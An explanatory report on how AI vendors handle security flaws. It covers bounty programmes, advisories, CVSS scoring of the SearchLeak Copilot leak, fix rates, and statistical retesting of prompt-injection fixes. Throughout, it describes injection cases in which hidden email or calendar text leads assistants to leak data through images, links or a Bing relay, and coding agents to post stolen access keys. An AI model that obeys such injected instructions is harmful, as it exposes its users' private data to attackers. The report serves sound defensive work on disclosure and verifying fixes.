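In its first rules for AI products, Google (2023) accepted reports of prompt injections that were invisible to the victim and changed the victim's account or belongings. Google moved AI flaws to a dedicated programme in October 2025. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) explain in *How we're securing the AI frontier* that users should report unsafe content through the product itself, because the feedback tool records the context and model version.

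OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives, as an example of an accepted flaw, an injection that summarises someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker. This closely resembles Ana's case. SecurityWeek reports rewards of up to $15,000 for leaking sensitive data from a flagship product, and $20,000 for altering a victim's account or data. In FireTail's demonstration, the hidden calendar text that Google declined to filter neither leaked sensitive data nor altered a victim's account or data.

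Anthropic limits its public bounty to flaws in its infrastructure and code, and excludes issues with "model content and responses". Ana's leak would involve both the model's response, which contains the address, and the app's code, which loads the picture, so a researcher could not be sure in advance that the report would qualify. Anthropic may pay $100 for a report that leads it to document a risk.

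Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that works across a wide range of prompts. Accepted applicants receive a set of harmful biology questions to test it on. A shared test makes it easier to judge a jailbreak's impact, which avoids some of Google's difficulties. But participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers even resolved jailbreaks, so the public may never learn what Anthropic fixed.

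Microsoft pays $250 to $30,000 for reports of flaws in consumer Copilot. It excludes attempts to reveal the system prompt and injections that have no security impact on anyone except the attacker. It may also refuse to pay for a type of flaw if it is already investigating a broad fix. This saves money on duplicates but gives researchers less reason to look for variants while Microsoft is designing the fix, when reports of them would be most useful.

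EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak affected a different product, Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft ran a bounty for Copilot from February 17 to March 18, 2026, open only to participants in a hacking event. Other researchers can still report Copilot flaws, which Microsoft considers under its other programmes.

If a vendor excludes a researcher's finding, the researcher may be able to sell it elsewhere. 0DIN, a bounty programme with a Mozilla contact address, accepts jailbreaks of many companies' models, including Claude Fable 5. It also covers apps, including Copilot and OpenAI's Atlas browser, and offers $5,000 to $15,000 for attacks on them that run commands or contact an attacker's server.

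### Advisories for flaws that customers cannot patch

Vendors traditionally publish advisories to tell customers to install an update. When a vendor has already fixed the flaw on its own servers, an advisory gives researchers an identifier to cite if they find something similar, and alerts customers who may want to search their logs. SearchLeak's record, whose stated purpose is "to provide further transparency", follows Microsoft's 2024 commitment to issue CVEs for critical cloud flaws. Because that commitment covers critical flaws, Microsoft's own severity ratings largely determine which flaws customers hear about.

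Judging by their rules, the other three companies have made weaker commitments. Anthropic offers to credit researchers in any public disclosure it makes, but does not promise to make one. Its earlier policy, which closed in May (Anthropic, 2026), was more explicit about this, with the words "to the extent we choose". Google lets researchers publish as long as they first give it time for a fix, which Brown and Jaycox sum up as "we buy bugs, not silence". Most of the public detail about individual ChatGPT flaws comes from those who found them, such as Tenable and Radware.

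A case involving coding agents shows what happens when vendors leave publication to the finder. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes how the researcher Aonan Guan used prompt injection to steal access keys from three agents that work on GitHub, a code-sharing site owned by Microsoft. Anthropic, Google and GitHub each made one of the agents. The agents read text that outsiders could write, such as comments, and could post the keys where others could see them.

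All three companies paid Guan, but none published an advisory or a CVE. Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10, paid $100, and added a warning to its documentation. GitHub first dismissed the report as a known issue that it could not reproduce, then paid $500. The lack of advisories matters more for such a tool than for a hosted chat product, because some customers stay on an old version. Without a CVE, their security scanners would not warn them.

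### How SearchLeak scored both 6.5 and 7.5

Microsoft labels SearchLeak critical but gives it a CVSS score of 6.5 (medium). The US National Vulnerability Database scores it 7.5 (high). Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) attributes the difference in scores to disagreement over whether the attack requires user action.

The arithmetic bears this out. Version 3.1 of CVSS, which Microsoft used, turns answers to standard questions into numbers. For a flaw whose effects stay within the vulnerable system, the base score is the sum of two parts, rounded up to one decimal place:

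impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*))

exploitability = 8.22 × *AV* × *AC* × *PR* × *UI*

*C*, *I* and *A* measure the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. SearchLeak only exposed data, so *C* has its highest value, 0.56, and *I* and *A* are zero. The second line covers where the attacker can attack from (*AV* = 0.85 for anywhere on the internet), how complex the attack is (*AC* = 0.77 for simple), what access the attacker needs beforehand (*PR* = 0.85 for none) and whether a user must take part (*UI*).

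| | Microsoft | National Vulnerability Database |
|---|---|---|
| Must a user take part? | Yes, so *UI* = 0.62 | No, so *UI* = 0.85 |
| Impact | 3.60 | 3.60 |
| Exploitability | 2.84 | 3.89 |
| Base score | 6.5 | 7.5 |

If the database agreed with Microsoft on everything else, this one answer accounts for the whole difference. Microsoft's answer fits the attack better because the victim had to click a link. The one-sentence description in Microsoft's record doesn't mention the click, which may have contributed to the disagreement.

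Neither score explains the critical label. Under this formula, a flaw that only exposes data can score at most 7.5, even if it exposes a whole mailbox without a click. CVSS's second formula, for flaws whose effects spread to other systems, raises the limit only to 8.6, and the critical range starts at 9.0. The label must therefore come from another scale, probably Microsoft's own "bug bars", which set severity levels for AI systems and online services and are mentioned in its *Exciting updates to the Copilot AI bounty program* (2025). A company that sorts its alerts by CVSS score could easily overlook a leak that Microsoft considers critical.

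The record also leaves out most of what a customer would need to assess the damage. It gives its publication date, June 4, but not when Microsoft received the report or fixed the flaw, so customers can't work out how long they were exposed. It names the product only as "M365 Copilot", without mentioning the search page. Varonis's article, published 11 days after the record, would help a company decide what to check. According to Expert Insights, it warned that the exposed data could include one-time passcodes, password-reset links and salary files.

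### How many AI flaws companies fix

Advisories normally appear after a fix, so they can't show what share of flaws vendors leave open. Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* reports figures on this from penetration tests, in which a company hires testers to attack its own systems. Cobalt sells these tests, and its data come from its customers' AI applications. They don't show how quickly OpenAI or Microsoft repairs a chat product.

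In Cobalt's 2026 data, customers had resolved 38.4% of the flaws in AI applications, compared with 77.3% of those in APIs, the interfaces through which programs communicate. It is unclear whether the 38.4% covers all AI flaws or only the high-risk ones. Cobalt describes it as two unresolved high-risk flaws for every resolved one, but 38.4% means about 1.6 unresolved flaws for every resolved one. Prompt injection was the most common finding, at 37.6%, and insecure handling of the model's output made up another 10.2%.

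The median time to resolve a high-risk AI flaw rose from 19 days in 2025 to 36 days in 2026. Cobalt considers this a sign of progress, because the share of flaws resolved rose by 17 percentage points and customers had presumably moved from easy repairs to harder ones. This is plausible, but Cobalt gives no breakdown by difficulty. The median also appears to count only resolved flaws. If the 38.4% resolution rate applies to high-risk flaws, more than half of them were still open, and the typical flaw had taken longer than the published median.

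## What a retest can show about a fix

A vendor that tells a researcher a flaw is fixed may mean only that the reported attack no longer works. A customer told the same thing probably assumes that similar attacks fail too, that the fix covers every app, and that it will last. These are four separate claims, and testing one reveals little about the others. In the table, a surface is any place where someone uses the product, such as the website, a phone app or a panel inside a mail program.

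| What "fixed" may mean | What a test has to do | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|
| The reported input no longer works | Repeat the original attack, many times if it never worked reliably | The vendor or an outsider |
| Its variants do not work | Change the wording, source, format and destination, or read the code | Both can try variants, but only the vendor can read the code |
| Every app and surface has the fix | Repeat the test wherever the product displays or acts on an answer | Outsiders can test released apps, but only the vendor has the full list |
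| Later releases keep the fix | Repeat the test for every release | The vendor can test before a release, outsiders only after it |

OpenAI's url_safe check stopped the reported leak on the website but not in the iPhone app, and the rule that stopped ShadowLeak did not stop the ZombieAgent variant. Outsiders sometimes can't tell a variant of an attack from a regression in the fix, as with ReLeak's route through Bing.

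The claim that a fix will last is the hardest to test, because nobody can test a future release. *The Remediation Gap*, an article by the security company Secuna, gives an example from OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers. OpenSSH's developers correctly fixed a flaw in 2006. About 14 years later, a change that seemed to have nothing to do with security undid the fix, and nobody noticed until researchers at the security company Qualys rediscovered the flaw in 2024. By then, more than 14 million OpenSSH installations on the internet were potentially vulnerable. Anyone could have caught the mistake by reading the change in OpenSSH's public code, but outsiders cannot check changes to ChatGPT or Copilot this way.

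### How many failed attempts are enough

A language model may respond differently each time it reads the same email, so one failed attack proves very little. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt. The chance of *n* failures in a row is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with such a run, we set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

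*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

This is the 95% upper limit. If the true rate were any higher, a tester would have less than a 5% chance of seeing no successes. For a large number of attempts *n*, the limit is close to 3/*n*, so halving it takes about twice as many attempts.

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper limit on the success rate | Leaks from 10,000 emails at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 1,391 |
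| 100 | 3.0% | 295 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 99 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

The attack's true success rate may be zero, but 20 failed attempts offer little reassurance when an attacker can send the same email to thousands of people.

A retest can more easily show whether the vendor changed anything at all, provided the original report recorded how often the attack worked. If the attack used to succeed half the time and nothing has changed, the chance of 20 failures in a row is about one in a million. With an original success rate of 10%, that chance is 12%, so 20 failures are only weak evidence of a fix.

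The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that the system stays the same. Attempts within one conversation are not independent, because earlier answers are part of the model's input, and an assistant with long-term memory may also carry information into new conversations. If the vendor replaces the model halfway through 300 attempts, the tester has two sets of 150, each with a limit of 2.0%, and only the later set describes the current product.

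The limit on the success rate also applies only to the exact attack that the tester repeated. If an attack that uses a picture fails 300 times, the tester still has no limit for one that uses a link. If the tester instead tried 300 variants once each and all of them failed, the limit of about 1% would apply only to their average success rate. One variant might still work 90% of the time and have failed by chance. An attacker would look for that one, or for a variant that the tester never thought of.

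### Rules that outsiders can read

Testers don't need this arithmetic for a fixed rule such as a CSP. If the CSP's list of allowed image sources omits the attacker's server, the browser will always refuse to load an image directly from it, whatever the model writes. Testers can read the list in the browser's developer tools, which is better evidence on this one point than 300 failed attacks.

The tester still has to read the CSP on every page that can display an answer and check its rules for each type of file, because some may be looser than others, as Copilot's were for fonts. A phone app that renders the answer itself may not use a CSP at all. The CSP also doesn't show what a permitted site does with the requests it receives, and Bing, which Copilot's CSP permitted, was used to relay Copilot's data.

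Outsiders can't read a rule that runs on the vendor's servers unless the vendor publishes it. Rehberger writes on Embrace The Red that he advised OpenAI to publish the list of domains url_safe approves, and to give business customers settings they could change themselves. Anyone could then have noticed a storage service on the list that rents space to strangers, without attacking ChatGPT. The list would also have helped attackers, though they could find the same domains by trial and error, as he did.

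### Why a failed attack can mislead

A vendor may release a change to a small share of users first. If 10% of accounts still have the old version, a tester with one account has a 90% chance of missing it, no matter how many attempts they make. The formula for attempts also applies to accounts, so the tester would need 29 accounts for a 95% chance of including at least one with the old version. Accounts also differ in models, features and administrator settings. For example, Microsoft's mail scan might quarantine a test email at a company with the Plan 2 licence, while the same email reaches Copilot at a company without that licence.

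A model update can make an attack fail by accident, and the next update may make it work again. Even a small redesign can stop the original steps from working. *Retesting Pentests*, a guide from the bug bounty platform HackerOne, mentions this as a reason a customer might reject a retest.

A block on the researcher's server is more misleading. The vendor knows the server's address from the report and may have blocked it on the first day as a stopgap. The attack then fails every time for the researcher but still works for anyone using a different server. A classifier trained on the report's text can have the same effect, because it may recognise that text but miss a rewording.

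Terms of use limit how thoroughly an outsider can check a fix. Hundreds of injected emails look like an attack, and if the vendor suspends the account, every later attempt fails. Piao and colleagues found that 73% of the disclosure policies that mention AI include rules for testing. One policy prohibits any action that could harm the vendor's language models, so a researcher can't be sure whether 300 attempts are too many. Of the policies that mention AI, 67% offer some form of legal protection, compared with 18% of those that don't. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* advises vendors to process a valid report as usual even if they suspect that the finder broke their rules.

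### What the disclosure standards ask for

Two international standards cover how vendors handle reports of flaws. ISO/IEC 29147 covers communication with reporters and users, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers the vendor's internal work, including the fix. Both call the fix a remediation, which ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2020), the European edition of 29147, defines as a change that removes or mitigates a vulnerability.

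CERT/CC's *Analysis and Remediation* uses a stricter definition from the US Department of Defense, under which remediation eliminates the vulnerability, while mitigation only reduces its impact. Suppose the vendor of Ana's assistant blocks outside pictures but the model still follows the stranger's instructions. If the vulnerability is the injection, the vendor has remediated it by the ISO/IEC definition but only mitigated it by CERT/CC's. When an advisory uses "remediation" without defining it, readers therefore can't tell whether the weakness still exists.

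ISO/IEC 29147 leaves the testing of fixes to its companion standard, ISO/IEC 30111. The current edition, *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability handling processes* (2019), recommends that vendors document their process so that they can repeat it. It also requires an internal policy, which should include a target schedule for developing fixes. Ruiz summarises the later clauses in an article for the security company Fluid Attacks, *ISO/IEC 30111*. Vendors should test a fix on the affected platforms and have enough evidence that it adds no new flaws and does not break the product. They should rethink a fix that fails, keep updating a released fix for as long as necessary, and monitor whether their fixes are complete.

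These recommendations touch on all four meanings of "fixed", but they assign the work to the vendor, and customers of a hosted product rarely see the results. The 2019 edition addresses vendors, while the working draft of the third edition, ISO/IEC's *Cybersecurity — Vulnerability handling and disclosure processes*, applies to anyone involved in handling vulnerabilities.

CERT/CC warns that a report often describes one path to a flaw when other paths lead to the same code. It advises developers to explore those other paths before they concentrate on the reported conditions, and to check whether anyone has reused the flawed code elsewhere. CERT/CC has seen the same flaw in several projects because one developer had copied the code into each of them. In a chat product, the code that displays answers is an obvious candidate for reuse.

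CERT/CC's *Deployment* recommends that vendors and reporters watch for problems with a fix after publication and update the advisory if necessary. Most of its advice concerns customers who don't install patches. When two committees of the US Congress asked about the Meltdown and Spectre processor flaws, CERT/CC agreed with them that a patch can be available without being deployed. A hosted service mostly avoids this problem because the vendor deploys its own fixes, though a staged rollout or an outdated phone app can still leave some users without the fix.

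CERT/CC also lists 21 common problems in disclosure, including vendors who stop responding, leaks and unexpected media attention. The list does not include incomplete fixes.

### Paid retests

Bounty platforms let a company pay the original researcher to check a fix. HackerOne's *Retesting* describes a form where the researcher states whether they can still reproduce the reported vulnerability and briefly summarises the test, with any evidence. If the company accepts the result, the researcher gets paid whichever answer they gave. This is sensible because paying only for confirmed fixes would reward careless testing. In programmes that don't pay for reports, HackerOne's own triage staff do the retest if the company uses its triage service.

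The form has no field for the number of attempts. For an ordinary website flaw, one attempt is usually enough to show whether the fix works. But if an injection works 10% of the time, a researcher who tries it once will most likely report that it no longer works, even if the company has changed nothing.

The platforms differ on whether a retest covers variants. Intigriti's *Retesting submissions* limits the retest to the original demonstration and requires screenshots to prove that the researcher repeated it. Researchers submit any bypass as a new report. This keeps the retest small and gives the researcher a chance at a second reward, but it also allows a company to close the original report as fixed on the same day that it receives a bypass of the fix. A high share of closed reports there is therefore little evidence that the fixes stop variants.

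Bugcrowd's *Retesting Submissions* extends the retest to variants of the flaw, and mentions that a customer may order a retest before a new release to check for regressions. Bugcrowd's *Submission Retesting* encourages researchers to try to bypass the patch for further rewards, within each programme's rules.

HackerOne also runs penetration tests, which include unlimited retests, typically for 30 or 90 days. In its sample schedule, one of four flaws needs three retests before the testers can confirm the fix. After that period, the customer sets a fee of at least $50 per retest. A retest with 300 attempts at a minute each would take five hours, so the tester would earn $10 an hour at the minimum fee, though HackerOne suggests paying more for findings that take more effort to reproduce.

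Customers can also send the changed code to HackerOne's reviewers, who usually respond within 90 minutes and can help judge whether a flaw is isolated or systematic. Testing from outside would not reliably answer that question, no matter how many attempts were made. The reviewers send their results to the customer's team, and the penetration testers do not see them.

### Patches that stop only the sample attack

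Repeating the original attack may not be enough to verify a fix, because a patch can block that attack without removing the underlying weakness. In 1Password's study of patches written by AI, *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), most patches left the weakness in place. 1Password, which sells security software, had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write 6,480 patches for six recently disclosed flaws in open-source software. It excluded 400 attempts in which the model seemed to have looked for the official patch.

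Of the remaining 6,080 patches, 26.0% fixed the flaw cleanly and 20.1% fixed it but also changed other program behaviour, for instance by rejecting valid input. The other 53.9% left the flaw open, added a new one, or both. Clean fixes made up 31% of patches when the models received only correct guidance and 15% when they received wrong information about the cause or the direction of the fix.

More than a third of the patches that 1Password counted as fixing the flaw were also fragile, because they blocked the way to a dangerous component but left it in place. One of the six flaws was in Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI features into Java programs, where user input could reach an unsafe expression evaluator. Both models often neutralised certain characters in the input, when the correct fix was to replace the evaluator with a restricted one. Such a patch may stop the sample attack but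 let a different input through. A vendor that blocked only the stranger's server in Ana's case would make the same mistake.

The percentages do not apply to ChatGPT or Copilot. 1Password chose flaws that needed changes in several places, deliberately put wrong information in some prompts, and used the models' default settings. It acknowledges that these constraints may have limited the models' performance, and both companies have since released stronger models. 1Password also did not measure how often human engineers write fragile patches.

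Anthropic told 1Password that patches are now written faster than they are verified. It had made a similar point in a May 2026 update on Project Glasswing, its effort to find and fix software flaws with AI. Anthropic wrote that progress used to be limited by how fast flaws were found, and is now limited by how fast they are verified, disclosed and patched. 1Password's costs are consistent with this. An attempt at a patch, including automatic validation, cost an average of $2.11 with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8, not counting the work of confirming that the patch fully closes the flaw.

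Anthropic recommends verifying patches by running the program instead of only inspecting the code, with human experts as the final reviewers for now. This is good advice if the tests include variants of the original attack. A fragile Spring AI patch could pass a test that runs only the sample attack, while a reviewer who read the code would see that the unsafe evaluator was still there. The vendor of a hosted product can run variants and read the code, but outsiders can only run the product, so their retest depends on how well they choose variants.

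### A retest plan for Ana's picture

Suppose the vendor of Ana's assistant declares the leak fixed on Monday, January 11, 2027, and allows the researcher who found it to retest. In the original report, 12 of 20 attempts caused a leak. The researcher uses their own test accounts and mailboxes, an invented codename instead of a real secret, the server from the report, and a new server the vendor doesn't know about.

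Before starting, the researcher opens an image URL on each server in an ordinary browser to confirm that the log records the request. They also have the assistant summarise a harmless email to confirm that it can read the mailbox. Without these checks, a broken log or an unreadable mailbox could be mistaken for a fix. The researcher then runs each attempt in a new conversation with the assistant's memory switched off.

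The researcher runs seven cases on the website, all but one of them with the new server.

| Case | What it checks | Attempts | Upper limit if all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original email, original server | Whether anything has changed | 20 | 13.9% |
| Original email, new server | Whether the vendor blocked only the old server | 300 | 1.0% |
| Reworded email | Whether a filter recognises only the old wording | 100 | 3.0% |
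| Shared file instead of an email | Whether the fix covers other sources | 100 | 3.0% |
| Picture in another notation | Whether the sanitiser and the app interpret the answer alike | 100 | 3.0% |
| Link instead of a picture | Whether the fix covers links | 100 | 3.0% |
| Choice among ready-made addresses | Whether data can leave without any change to an address | 100 | 3.0% |

Twenty attempts are enough for the original email and server because the attack used to work 60% of the time. If nothing had changed, the chance of 20 failures would be about one in 90 million. The researcher splits the 300 attempts with the new server equally among a free, a paid and a company account. The 1.0% limit assumes that the attack is equally likely to work on all three. The limit for any one account alone is 3.0%.

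The tester then tries the original email with the new server 100 times on each of four other surfaces: the desktop app, the iPhone app, the Android app and the panel in the mail program. This brings the total to 1,220 attempts, or about 20 hours at a minute each. A script would be faster if the vendor's terms allow one.

The fix passes if neither server receives a request from the assistant or its apps, and no answer contains a working link with the codename in its address. A request without the codename also counts as a failure, because the product still contacted a stranger's server. One failure is enough to reject the fix, and the researcher reports it privately with the date, surface and account type. If the vendor suspends an account or changes the model partway through, the affected cases are inconclusive and the researcher has to repeat them.

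The researcher should also record how far each attempt got. If the model never wrote the picture's address, the 300 attempts tested the input filter and the model but not the app's restrictions on pictures. If the model wrote the address 40 times and the app refused to load it each time, the upper limit on the restrictions' failure rate is 7.2% at 95% confidence. For the website, the researcher may be able to tell from the CSP whether the browser would block the picture.

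The vendor can check the apps with much less work by skipping the model and giving each app a prepared answer that contains a picture. Testing three notations on five surfaces takes only 15 tests, as long as each app treats the same answer the same way every time. The vendor should also test the screens that only its staff or developers use, such as log viewers, and run all the tests automatically before every release.

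The researcher runs a smaller version of the test again on January 25, when a staged rollout has probably finished, and then on April 12, July 12 and October 11. They also run it within a week of any new model, app or feature that displays answers or opens addresses. This version has 330 attempts, 30 for each of the seven cases and each of the four other surfaces. Thirty attempts would almost certainly reveal a return of the original 60% success rate, and would detect a 10% rate about 96% of the time. A leak that came back the day after one of these tests could still go unnoticed for three months, unless the vendor's own tests caught it.
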